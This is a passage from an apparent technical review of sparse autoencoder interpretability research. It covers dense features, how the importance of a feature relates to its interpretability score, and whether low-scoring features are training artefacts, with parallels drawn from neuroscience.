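where the vectors $u_k$ have length 1, are at right angles to one another and together span the subspace. Then they trained a new SAE on $x'$. As a control, they trained another after removing the subspace of an equal number of non-dense features. They did all this with SAEs of 16,384 and 32,768 features.

The new SAE had far fewer dense features than either the original or the control. If the training procedure caused dense features, it should have produced a new set here too. The paper's introduction reports "virtually" none, and an earlier workshop version, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports none. Longer training didn't remove dense features either, as their number stabilized early.

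This is good evidence that something in the activations gives rise to dense features, but it isn't evidence that the model uses it. A high-variance direction would produce dense features whether or not the model used it. The test also covers only the last layer, where the dense features differ from those in earlier layers.

Many dense features come in pairs that point in opposite directions, like features 1 and 3 in the toy example in the first section, because an SAE needs two features for a quantity that can go either way. Sun and colleagues measured this with a score for each feature $i$:

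$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(w_i, w_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

Here $w$ and $d$ are the encoder weights and decoder directions, and the cosine of two opposite vectors is −1. Most features that fire on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. Two near-duplicate features would also score high, but the researchers found no such cases.

The pairs make it harder to interpret one feature at a time, because each feature represents only half of a scale. The choice of scale may also be partly arbitrary. According to the workshop version, SAEs trained from different random starting points found the same dense subspace but different individual features within it.

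### Six classes of dense feature

Sun and colleagues then sorted the dense features in Gemma Scope SAEs into classes, using a separate test for each class. They chose the cut-offs to illustrate the classes and don't regard the tests as perfect.

| Class | What the features follow | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4, positive or negative |
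| Context-binding | One of the topics in the current text | Over 75% of changes under steering go the right way |
| Nullspace | Signals that the output weights almost ignore | Over 0.2 of the encoder weight lies in the ten weakest output directions |
| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens share a first character |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | AUC above 0.75 |
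| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

To study the position features, the researchers ran 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each through the model and measured how far each activation vector pointed along each feature's direction. They compared this with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. Features that track position in a sentence or paragraph were common before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole text appeared throughout the model. One paragraph feature did not respond to line breaks that the researchers had added only for formatting, so it seems to track real paragraphs.

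Such information is useful to a model. The length of a sentence so far, for example, helps it predict a full stop. But like the sixth-word feature, these features fire on tokens that have only their position in common, and someone reading a short passage can't tell how far it is from the start of a long text.

The nullspace features look even more like noise. The model multiplies its final activation vector by its output weights to get a score for each possible next token, and some directions in activation space hardly affect these scores. Sun and colleagues ranked the directions by their effect and took the ten weakest. In the layer-25 SAE, 99.6% of features had less than 0.2 of their encoder weight in these ten directions. Of the features that had more, 75% were dense, and these made up 40% of all the dense features in the SAE. The tokens that activate them show no clear pattern, and the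 tokens they promote are mostly uninterpretable and rare in the training data. Inspecting these two sets of tokens, the usual way to interpret a feature, would not reveal a function.

Some features that looked uninterpretable affect how confident the model is. Before the output step, the model rescales its activation vector to a standard size, an operation called RMSNorm. A large component that the output weights ignore still counts towards that size, so the rescaling shrinks everything else. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 4 and 2, the first has a probability of 0.88. If the extra component halves both scores, that probability falls to 0.73. The tokens keep the same order, but the entropy of the prediction, which measures how spread out it is, rises from 0.53 to 0.84 bits.

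To test this, Sun and colleagues removed the information along each direction and measured how much the entropy changed. Some nullspace features had a far larger effect than 50 randomly chosen features. Removing the pair with the strongest effect lowered the entropy, as the mechanism predicts, and the effect shrank substantially when the researchers held the rescaling fixed. This is causal evidence that some nullspace features have a function. Others had a negligible effect on entropy, and Sun and colleagues can only speculate about what they do.

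Alphabet features are easy to understand once someone looks at the output. At layer 25, 114 features passed the test. Of these, 21 were dense, making up about a fifth of all the dense features in that SAE. One feature fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. The tokens that activate it needn't contain an R, because the feature concerns the next token.

The last two classes are less convincing as explanations. Single parts of speech predicted the firing of dense features poorly, so Sun and colleagues pooled nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into "meaningful words". The pooled category predicted the firing of many dense features in early layers with an AUC (here the same as balanced accuracy) of about 0.8, which is well above chance but leaves much of the firing unexplained. The principal-component class contains a pair of features close to the direction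 of greatest variance. This describes their direction but not their function, and Sun and colleagues say these features are generally not immediately interpretable.

### When the meaning changes from text to text

Context-binding features are the hardest case for any method that gives each feature one description. They occur mainly in the middle layers and fire on long stretches of text. In one text, a feature from layer 12 seemed to fire on facts about a casino, and its opposite on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two features seemed to fire on healthcare and a press conference.

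Sun and colleagues tested such pairs by steering. For each pair, they took texts of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each feature had fired for at least five tokens in a row. The model then continued each text three times, once without steering and once steered towards each feature. To steer, the researchers removed the activation vector's component along the pair's directions and added the chosen feature at twice its earlier activation in that text. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify each continuation as more like the first feature's phrases, more like the second's, or unclear.

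Steering often changed the verdict. For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of the changes were towards the feature the researchers had steered to, and for one pair in layer 12, 76.5% were. If steering had no effect, about half would go each way.

The researchers then had the judge compare continuations with phrases on which the features had fired in other texts. Across the eleven pairs they list, the judge answered "unclear" 2% to 5% of the time with phrases from the same text and 53% to 80% of the time with phrases from other texts. Some of this gap was inevitable, because a continuation about a casino will resemble other phrases about that casino regardless of the steering. But a feature with a fixed topic, like the Golden Gate Bridge feature, should have produced continuations that also matched its examples from other texts.

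A language model's written explanations of the layer-12 feature also depended on whether the examples came from one text or several. Given five examples from a single text, the model explained the feature as being about a particular rock band, a series of novels or childhood trauma, depending on the text. When the examples came from different texts, it wrote vague phrases such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". The standard pipeline mixes examples from many texts, so it would probably give this feature a vague explanation and a low score.

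Sun and colleagues suggest that these directions work like registers in a computer, holding whichever idea is currently active. The main alternative, which they also give, is that the features represent some general property too abstract to name. The steering results fit both accounts, but in their examples, four of the ten explanations written from mixed texts mention specific named or identifiable things, which slightly supports the alternative. A feature for "the particular thing under discussion" would have a fixed meaning and still pick out different topics in different texts.

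### How far the results on dense features extend

Sun and colleagues don't claim that every dense feature is meaningful, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of several sparse features. Others may be arbitrary combinations of the model's real directions, because dense features fire together so often that many combinations would reconstruct the activations equally well. Nearly all their work on what the features mean used one model, with a single SAE size and sparsity at each layer.

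Anthropic's researchers reached a similar result with a transcoder, which predicts the output of a model's MLP blocks instead of rebuilding its activations. They found plausible interpretations for six of the ten densest of its 30 million features, mostly about grammar or punctuation, such as places where a sentence is unlikely to end. This evidence is weaker than Sun and colleagues' interventions because it comes from inspecting the features. However, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes an SAE for a Pythia model in which about 10% of features fire more than 90% of the time. The paper calls this pathological, and it was the most extreme case among the SAEs tested.

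Some researchers now look for useful features among the dense ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) looks there for features specific to one language. Filtering by firing frequency beforehand would have removed these dense features.

### Image features that needed a different display

Sometimes a feature looks uninterpretable because of how researchers display it. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied models that cut an image into hundreds of small patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. They trained SAEs on three such models and annotated 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in all.

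Researchers usually show the whole images that activate a feature most strongly. According to the appendix of *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, this often fails for early layers, where a feature may fire on a single patch. When Kim, Kim and colleagues displayed the patches as well, they found early-layer features consistently interpretable. One detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits neatly inside a single patch. Someone looking at whole images would see the feature fire on some corners and not on similar ones, for no apparent reason.

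Other features fire at a fixed place in the image, whatever is there. The researchers found these by measuring how much a patch's position reveals about whether the feature fires. A map of the feature's average activation at each position shows this pattern clearly, but the images that activate it would look randomly chosen.

Kim, Kim and colleagues compared features with neurons by rating 640 displays per layer without knowing which kind each one showed. They scored each display 1 for interpretable, 0.5 for maybe or 0 for no. Sixteen students with no background in the field also rated displays. Both groups found features more interpretable than neurons in every layer, but ratings were generally lower in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. The researchers attribute the lower ratings to abstraction, since middle-layer features often represented things like the space between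 two objects or a vanishing point, which took considerable effort to recognise.

This is similar to the bias that hard filtering might cause, but with human raters instead of a language model. However, the explanation rests on the researchers' impressions while annotating, and they didn't measure abstraction separately. Middle-layer features could also be more polysemantic, which would lower their ratings too. The claim about early layers is also based on experience with the displays, and the researchers don't report comparing ratings for the same features with and without patches. Still, anyone can check the rules that the corner and position detectors follow.

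### Sampling bias and mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists met the same problem decades earlier. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed cats and monkeys simple pictures, such as a black bar on a white background, and found neurons that respond only to very specific images. Technology Networks' *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way We Thought* describes this work, and its title suggests that the resulting account fits most visual neurons poorly.

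Bruno Olshausen, who developed his critique with David Field, lists five problems with the standard view of the primary visual cortex. The first three are biased sampling, biased stimuli and biased theories. On sampling, he points in his lecture slides to neurons with large electrical spikes, which electrodes pick up most easily. The three biases can reinforce one another. If researchers record the cells that are easiest to detect, show them bars and keep those that respond to bars, they will conclude that the visual cortex detects bars.

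A similar dispute concerns the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and memory, where many neurons respond to combinations of things. Rigotti and colleagues named this "mixed selectivity" in 2013. According to *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*, they analysed recordings from monkeys doing a memory task and found that neurons that respond non-linearly to combinations give the population's activity more dimensions, which lets a simple readout make more distinctions.

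Take two properties of a stimulus, $a$ and $b$, each either 0 or 1, and four neurons:

$$r_1 = a, \qquad r_2 = b, \qquad r_3 = a + b, \qquad r_4 = ab$$

The first two neurons have pure selectivity, the third mixes the properties linearly and the fourth mixes them non-linearly. Suppose another part of the brain has to detect when exactly one property is present, using only a weighted sum of the neurons' activity and a threshold. It can't do this with the first three neurons alone. With the fourth, it can use the sum $r_1 + r_2 - 2r_4$, which is 1 when exactly one property is present and 0 otherwise. There are 16 ways to sort the four possible stimuli into two groups (counting the cases where one group is empty), and this kind of readout can perform 14 of them without the fourth neuron and all 16 with it. A researcher who kept only the purely selective neurons would have discarded the fourth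 neuron, which this task requires.

Later work complicates this. In *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, 99.9% of the units in a simulated network showed mixed selectivity. The network was a reservoir, a model in which the internal connections are usually random and only the readout learns. Mixed responses can therefore arise even if the individual units were not shaped for the task, although a readout can still use them. Learning may also reduce mixing. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that as animals learned a task over several days, selectivity went from random and non-linearly mixed to "minimal and structured", and the new structure helped them apply the rule to new stimuli.

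A neuron may also look mixed because researchers tested the wrong variables. *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back* suggests that such neurons may encode something nobody has identified yet, and notes that other brain areas would need a way to separate the mixed signals. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* found pure and mixed neurons side by side in monkeys performing a number comparison task.

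He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) list mixed selectivity and polysemanticity together as an issue that neuroscience shares with AI interpretability. The comparison has limits, because researchers train SAEs specifically to separate mixed signals, so a mixed SAE feature may be a failure of the tool, while a mixed neuron is not. *Revisiting Persistent Neuronal Activity During Covert Spatial Attention* warns that averaging over neurons chosen by specific criteria can identify particular processes but misses most of the structure in single cells. This lesson about selection applies more directly to SAE features.

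### From single cases to a share

These cases show that some features a filter would discard have a function. The entropy features are the clearest example, because they fail the usual inspections, yet changing them alters the model's predictions in the expected way. But we can't tell from these cases what share of low-scoring features have a function, since researchers chose which groups to study and could name only the features that fitted one of their tests.

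Dense features are also a small group. The 21 dense alphabet features were about a fifth of all dense features in the layer-25 SAE, so it had roughly 105 dense features out of 16,384, or 0.6%. They matter out of proportion to their number because each fires on over a tenth of tokens, so on average at least ten are active at once. In the DECODE study, experts judged about half the features of an SAE of the same size to be noisy or badly explained. If dense features are about as rare there, nearly all of the features judged this way are sparse, and we can't infer from findings about dense features how many of them have a function.

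## Whether the interpretable features are the important ones

Like dense features, other low-scoring features may be more important than their number suggests, which would make filtering them out more harmful. If they are less important, hard filtering may do little harm. Researchers have looked for a link between interpretability and importance in several ways, and the results depend on how they measure importance.

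### Four measures of importance

The simplest measure is a feature's share of the total activation. On a token $x$, the share of feature $i$ is

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_{j} |f_j(x)|}$$

and averaging over many tokens gives its overall share. Ablation instead removes the feature's contribution and measures how much worse the model predicts the text:

$$\Delta_i = L(h - f_i d_i) - L(h)$$

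Here $L(h)$ is the model's prediction loss when the layer's activation vector is $h$. Importance for steering is how much adding the feature changes what the model writes, often in texts where the feature was inactive. Usefulness for a task is how much the feature helps someone do a job such as sorting documents, which may not involve the model's output.

An invented example shows how far these can differ. Suppose the activation vector at a token in a contract is (8, 2). Feature A has the direction (1, 0) and an activation of 8. Features B and C each have the direction (0, 1) and an activation of 1. The next layer ignores the first number in the vector and promotes the word "hereby" whenever the second is above 0.5.

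| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activation | 80% | 10% |
| Ablating it | No effect, because the next layer ignores it | No effect, because C keeps the second number at 1 |
| Steering with it in another text | No effect | The model writes "hereby" |
| Picking out contracts | Useful, if A fires only in contracts | Less useful, if B also fires in wedding vows |

Feature A is the most important by share and for the task, and feature B is the most important by steering, but ablating either one alone has no effect. B and C are duplicates, and ablating them together would remove "hereby", so ablating features one at a time understates the importance of those that have duplicates.

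### Class-selective neurons

The question is older than SAEs. In networks that classify images, some neurons respond much more to one class than to the others, which makes them easy to name. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, measure this with a selectivity index:

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all the others. A neuron that averages 0.9 on dogs and 0.1 on everything else has an index of 0.8.

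According to Leavitt and Morcos's review of earlier work, Morcos and colleagues found in 2018 that networks with more selective neurons did no better on new images, and sometimes did worse. Zhou and colleagues found in the same year that ablating a class-selective neuron lowered accuracy on particular classes, though not always the class the neuron responded to. Accuracy on other classes often rose enough to leave overall accuracy unchanged. Amjad and colleagues confirmed the result for single neurons, but when they ablated neurons cumulatively, selectivity seemed to help. Redundancy could explain the difference, as with features B and C.

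Results from language models are also mixed. Dalvi and colleagues found in 2019 that ablating neurons selective for linguistic properties did more damage than ablating less selective ones. Donnelly and Roegiest ablated a well-known sentiment neuron, and the results were inconclusive. The kind of selectivity may also matter. Ukita found that in image networks, the neurons most selective for edge orientation, a much less abstract property than class, were more important than less selective ones.

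Ablation has a further weakness, which is that the rest of the network developed with the neuron in place. It can't show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons to begin with. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training itself, by adding the average selectivity index to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \cdot \overline{SI}$$

A positive $\alpha$ rewards selectivity and a negative one penalises it. Reducing selectivity raised test accuracy by over 2% in one network. In another, cutting average selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested. The penalty also reduced selectivity in directions that combine several neurons, where an SAE would be used to look for it, so it had not merely moved the selectivity there from single neurons.

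Class-selective neurons may help mainly early in training, which could explain why networks learn them even if they don't need them later. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed a larger image network through training. Selectivity rose sharply during the first few passes through the data, then fell in the early and middle layers. Penalising selectivity from the start impaired learning, but penalising it from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. Ablating the selective neurons in these layers also did the most damage early in training, although even then, ablating random neurons there did more. The researchers conclude that the selective neurons left in the early and middle layers are mostly vestigial. In the last group of layers, however, class-selective neurons stayed important throughout training.

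Trained image classifiers mostly don't depend on the neurons that are easiest to name, except near the output. This is only suggestive for SAEs, because class selectivity is a narrow kind of interpretability. An edge detector can have almost no class selectivity and still be easy to understand.

### Ablating the simplest SAE features

Few studies seem to compare ablation loss directly with interpretability scores for SAE features. The nearest evidence concerns the simplest features, those that fire on one word and its variants, like the hypothetical "Thursday" feature. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied these in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* In GPT-2 Small, 64% of the stored explanations of these features contained the word, compared with 8% for polysemantic features.

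The researchers ablated each feature wherever it was active and recorded the change in the model's logit for the feature's word (the score that the model converts into a probability). In 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE, ablating single-token features lowered this logit significantly more than ablating controls of similar activation strength. The method used to find the features could have favoured this result, because it looked for directions close to a word's embedding, the vector that represents the word when it enters the model. But the effect remained in eight of nine layers when the researchers also matched the controls on closeness to the embedding.

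Simple features affect the model, though often not by much. Just over half of the features were for content nouns, and ablating one of these lowered the word's logit by 0.063 on average, which reduces the odds of the word by about 6%. For digits and numbers, the average drop was 0.52, which reduces the odds by about 41%.

The test also favours simple features, because it measures only the logit of the word on which the feature fires. A feature that helps the model close brackets could fail this test completely and still strongly affect the model's predictions.

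The results also depend on the SAE. Cho and colleagues checked whether, after the ablation, the word kept roughly the same rank among candidate words read off at the same layer. It did for 96% to 98% of features in the Llama Scope SAEs, but for only 62% to 71% in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2. They interpret a high percentage as a sign that other features compensate for the missing one. Such duplicates are fairly common. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang found that in about 30% of feature pairs with closely aligned directions, the two features fired at largely the same positions.

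Ablation shows that some of the features that are easiest to explain have real effects, but not whether low-scoring features have larger or smaller effects.

### Share of activation

The largest study of activation share, by Zhang and Wang, covers more than 600 SAEs. Activation is quite concentrated in these SAEs. In the median one, the ten features that fire most often, out of thousands, account for 7.8% of the activation on each input.

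To find out whether such features are harder to explain, they devised a ranking test called DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation). For each SAE it works as follows:

1. Run short sequences of 16 tokens through the model, calculate each feature's average share of activation, and drop features that fire in fewer than 80 sequences.
2. Sort the remaining features by share, divide them into quarters, and sample 20 features from each quarter.
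3. Show a language model the 20 sequences that activate the feature most strongly, without the activation values, and ask for an explanation of at most 15 words.
4. Take three other sequences, one each with high, middling and low activation, and ask the language model to put them in order using only the explanation.
5. Ask 20 such questions, and score the feature by the share of questions with all three sequences in the right order.

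Guessing would score about 17%, since three sequences have six possible orders. Every question has the same form however often the feature fires, so the test doesn't have a baseline problem like SAEBench's. But its first step excludes rare features. With the usual sample of 1,600 sequences, a feature has to fire in at least 5% of them to be included, so the study only compares fairly common features with one another.

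The quarter of features with the largest share scored 61.8% on average, compared with 64.1% for the other three quarters. The first group scored lower in 65.2% of the SAEs, but if share made no difference, this would happen in about 50% of them. With this many SAEs, a result this far from 50% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

But the gap is small, at less than half a question in 20. Suppose a filter has a cut-off of 60%, and scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points (an invented figure). Then 55% of the high-share features would pass, compared with 61% of the rest, and high-share features would fall from 25% of the set to 23%.

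SAE designs vary a good deal around this average. In the next table, a negative gap means that high-share features scored lower, and the last column compares the median number of active features with the length of the activation vector.

| SAE design | Gap in percentage points | Active features relative to vector length |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | −5.9 | 5% |
| TopK | −5.1 | 7% |
| Matryoshka | −4.0 | 5% |
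| P-anneal | −3.2 | 21% |
| ReLU | −1.1 | 33% |
| JumpReLU | +1.1 | 53% |
| Gated | +1.7 | 127% |

The gaps for JumpReLU and Gated SAEs are not statistically significant. Zhang and Wang suspect this is due to their training settings, which left so many features active in these SAEs that no feature had much of a share. The Gated SAEs were hardly sparse, as they typically had more active features than the vector has numbers. In a test on artificial data with sparsity controlled directly, all 15 JumpReLU SAEs showed a significant gap in a related measure, but only 3 of 15 Gated SAEs did. The explanation therefore looks right for JumpReLU but doubtful for Gated.

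The gap remained when the researchers allowed explanations of up to 60 words, when they compared features that fire about equally often, and when a much stronger language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote and judged the explanations for six of the SAEs. But it is far from universal. In the SAEs that the researchers trained on GPT-2 Small, high-share features scored higher than the rest (65.3% versus 62.6%). For three larger Qwen3 models, only 42% to 50% of SAEs showed the gap, which is no more than chance would produce. For Gemma 2 9B, 75% did.

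The most relevant check for hard filtering covered only two SAEs. Zhang and Wang chose two with large gaps in the ranking test, of 11.8 and 9.5 points, and the gaps disappeared when they scored the same features with a yes-or-no test on marked tokens, similar to fuzzing. The explanations of high-share features were as good as the others at separating active from inactive tokens but worse at predicting activation strength, as one would expect from features with a graded response. Most filters use yes-or-no tests, so if these two SAEs are typical, those filters don't remove high-share features more often than other features.

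A feature's share is its part in the SAE's reconstruction. Zhang and Wang describe high-share features as "those contributing most to model computation", but later layers may use a small component heavily and make no use of a large one. Some of Sun and colleagues' nullspace features, for example, had a negligible effect on the model's confidence.

By this measure, the most important features are slightly harder to explain in most of the SAEs tested, mainly because it is harder to predict how strongly they will fire. This difficulty is only weak evidence about whether the model relies on them.

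### Steering

Steering does test an effect on the model. Wang and colleagues, a separate group, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They gave each SAE an average interpretability score from SAEBench's test and then steered the model with 100 of its features. A language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the feature's concept ($C$), followed the user's instruction ($I$) and read fluently ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

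$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

It is zero if any of the three ratings is zero, so fluent text about the wrong thing earns nothing.

Kendall's rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and steering rankings was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this is the share of pairs of SAEs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. The SAE with the higher interpretability score was therefore also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token, and slightly negative among those with 520 or more, although each of these groups had only 15 SAEs.

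This correlation supports a modest link between interpretability and steering, but it comes from comparing whole SAEs. A filter chooses among the features of one SAE, where the relationship could be quite different. The correlation could still hold even if the features that are hardest to explain within an SAE were the best for steering.

Many features barely steer at all. Wang and colleagues credit this finding to a 2025 paper by Arad and colleagues, who showed that SAE steering works well if researchers choose features by their effect on the model's output. Wang and colleagues propose their own way of choosing. For a distribution $p$ over possible next tokens, they average the log-probabilities of the $k$ most likely ones and measure how much amplifying a feature changes the result:

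$$C_k(p) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j, \qquad \Delta C_k = C_k(p_{\text{amplified}}) - C_k(p_{\text{original}})$$

They keep the features with the largest changes in either direction. Choosing by effect improved the steering scores in all three models:

| How features are chosen | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
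| Arad and colleagues' output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in $C_k$ | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The scores in the last row are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best. The maximum possible score is 2, so steering was still poor after selection. But choosing features by $\Delta C_k$, which doesn't depend on their explanations, roughly doubled the scores.

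Wang and colleagues then report that the link with interpretability vanishes among the selected features, with a correlation of −0.069. This correlation is between an SAE's interpretability and the percentage by which selection improved its steering score, not its final score. If selection raises one SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.30 and another's from 0.20 to 0.50, the second steers better both before and after, but its gain is 150% and the first one's is 200%. More interpretable SAEs tended to start with higher scores, which makes large percentage gains harder. The result therefore shows only that interpretability doesn't predict how much an SAE benefits from selection, not that it is irrelevant among the features that steer well.

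In a preliminary note that Anthropic published in May 2026, researchers looked at two features that both fire on the word "green" in similar contexts and promote tokens related to green. Both were active when the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

The two features had different effects because they connect to different later features. The one that changed the answer leads to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model output "green". The other leads to features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing this second feature changed the answer to the code for blue. So a feature's importance can also depend on the prompt.

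To test how far such connections help in general, Anthropic's researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt, and the researchers asked a language model to rank the features by how likely each was to be that feature. A score of 0 means that the model always ranked the right feature first, and random ordering would average 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when given only the activating examples. Adding the later connections improved the score to 0.381, and adding the promoted tokens as well improved it to 0.355.

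Activating examples, which most interpretability scores are based on, were therefore little better than chance for identifying the feature that mattered. However, the researchers deliberately made the task hard by grouping features that look alike, and ten groups is a small sample.

Features that look different can also act alike. Zhang and Wang found two features in a small Pythia model, one that fires on "the" and one that fires on possessives such as "whose". They added each feature's direction to the model's activations in 18 unfinished phrases, such as "The committee's primary", where neither feature was active. Both directions made "aim" more likely by similar amounts. Explaining what activates each feature would not reveal this shared effect.

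An explanation of the inputs that activate a feature is a weak guide to the effect of steering with it. These studies show that filtering by interpretability score first may discard some features that steer well, but not that low-scoring features steer better than high-scoring ones.

### Usefulness for a task

The link between interpretability and usefulness varies from task to task. Zhang and Wang compared SAEBench's interpretability scores with its other tests across up to 246 SAEs. One test involves ablating features to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model while preserving its general abilities. SAEs with higher interpretability scores did better at this (a rank correlation of 0.49). Another test involves changing one attribute of an entity without altering the rest. Success there had a correlation of 0.97 with how accurately the SAE preserved the model's predictions. SAEs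 that were better at this tended to have lower interpretability scores (a correlation of −0.66), so choosing the most interpretable SAE could be a mistake for that task.

These comparisons are between SAEs, but Molinari, Shao and colleagues (2024) compared individual features in *Interpretable Company Similarity with Sparse Autoencoders*. Their results favour the interpretable ones. They ran the annual reports of American companies through Llama 3.1 8B, added up each SAE feature's activations over a report, and used the totals to group similar companies. Share prices moved together more closely within these groups than within standard industry categories.

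To measure a feature's importance to a group, the researchers set the feature to zero and added up the changes in the distances between the group's companies. They called a feature important if it belonged to the smallest set of features that accounted for at least half of the total change. A language model then explained a sample of 1,000 features, and they tested the explanations by fuzzing. The explanations scored 62% on average, compared with 51% for random explanations. The top 1% of features, those important to the most groups, averaged 80%. With a second method of grouping, the average was 77%.

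The top 1% contains only about ten features if it refers to the sample, but scores also tended to rise with importance across the wider range. This may be partly because adding up activations over a whole report favours features that fire often in company reports, and the explainer may have had more varied examples of those. The importance measure concerns distances between companies rather than the model's own predictions, so the model might make little use of the same features. For sorting companies, however, filtering by interpretability would have tended to keep the most important features.

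## Whether low-scoring features are artefacts that should be removed

A low-scoring feature could also be unimportant because it is an artefact of SAE training and doesn't correspond to anything in the model. If most low-scoring features are artefacts, removing them loses little, and people who search them for complicated rules will mostly find rules that aren't there. The evidence supports much of this argument, but the interpretability score is a poor test for artefacts, because many artefacts score well and many reproducible features score badly.

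### Features that depend on the random seed

SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If the features belong to the model, changing the seed shouldn't change them much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds and matched their features. They called a feature shared if its encoder weights and decoder direction each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other SAE. Two SAEs for Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42% of them. Two larger SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Among nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of one SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight.

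Paulo and Belrose also scored the explanations by detection. The average score was 0.72, and the middle half of the scores lay between 0.62 and 0.80. Features that appeared in more seeds scored higher on average, as one would expect if low-scoring features are often artefacts, but many features that appeared in only one seed also scored well. One of these, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865, although its closest counterpart in another SAE pointed in a quite different direction.

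With scores spread like this, raising the cut-off from 0.62 to 0.80 increases the share of features removed from 25% to 75%. Some other filters are much less sensitive to the choice of cut-off. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) identifies collapsed features by comparing each feature's encoder weights with its decoder direction. The similarities fall into two well-separated groups, so any cut-off between them gives nearly the same result.

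In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with 96 SAEs for GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a feature in a similar direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

The results support removing unstable features. Stable features scored higher, and the share with a perfect score was 4.5 times as large. Removing random unstable features also did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing random stable ones, even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features fire less often. Unstable features don't seem to be especially complex either. They tend to fire on a narrow range of tokens, and a typical explanation is "the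 substring 'Tor' at the start of words".

An interpretability cut-off would be a clumsy way to remove unstable features, though. Gerasimov and colleagues' counts imply that about 64% of the unstable features and 77% of the stable ones scored above 0.7, assuming they scored every feature. A cut-off at 0.7 would remove roughly 600 unstable features and 2,000 stable ones.

Researchers can measure stability directly instead, and they may not need a second SAE to do it. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), six statistics from a single training run predicted feature stability with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for firing frequency alone. In the same experiments, stability depended heavily on how many features the SAE allowed to be active at once. About 64% of features were stable with a limit of 64, 56% with a limit of 128, and almost none with a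 limit of 256.

An unstable feature may also reflect real structure that the SAE has divided up arbitrarily. Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 80 features with directions of their own and 20 whose directions all lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 almost every time, but each of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Each SAE had found the plane but divided it up differently. In GPT-2 too, the unstable features of different SAEs lay in much the same subspace. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable feature, but where it does, deleting the features would also delete the structure they share.

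Replacing unstable features may work better than deleting them. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from the features that reappeared most often across runs, then trained them briefly. These SAEs reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, and the average interpretability score rose from 0.82 to 0.85. During this training, however, some features drifted towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

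### How absorption produces arbitrary exceptions

SAE training can also produce a feature with a complicated rule when the model's own rule is simple. One way this happens is absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe in *A is for Absorption*. Suppose the model has one direction for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Both are present whenever the model processes "short", so an SAE with one feature for each would need two active features on that word. Training can reduce the cost as follows:

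1. The "short" feature's decoder direction takes on some of the "starts with S" direction, so that it can supply both.
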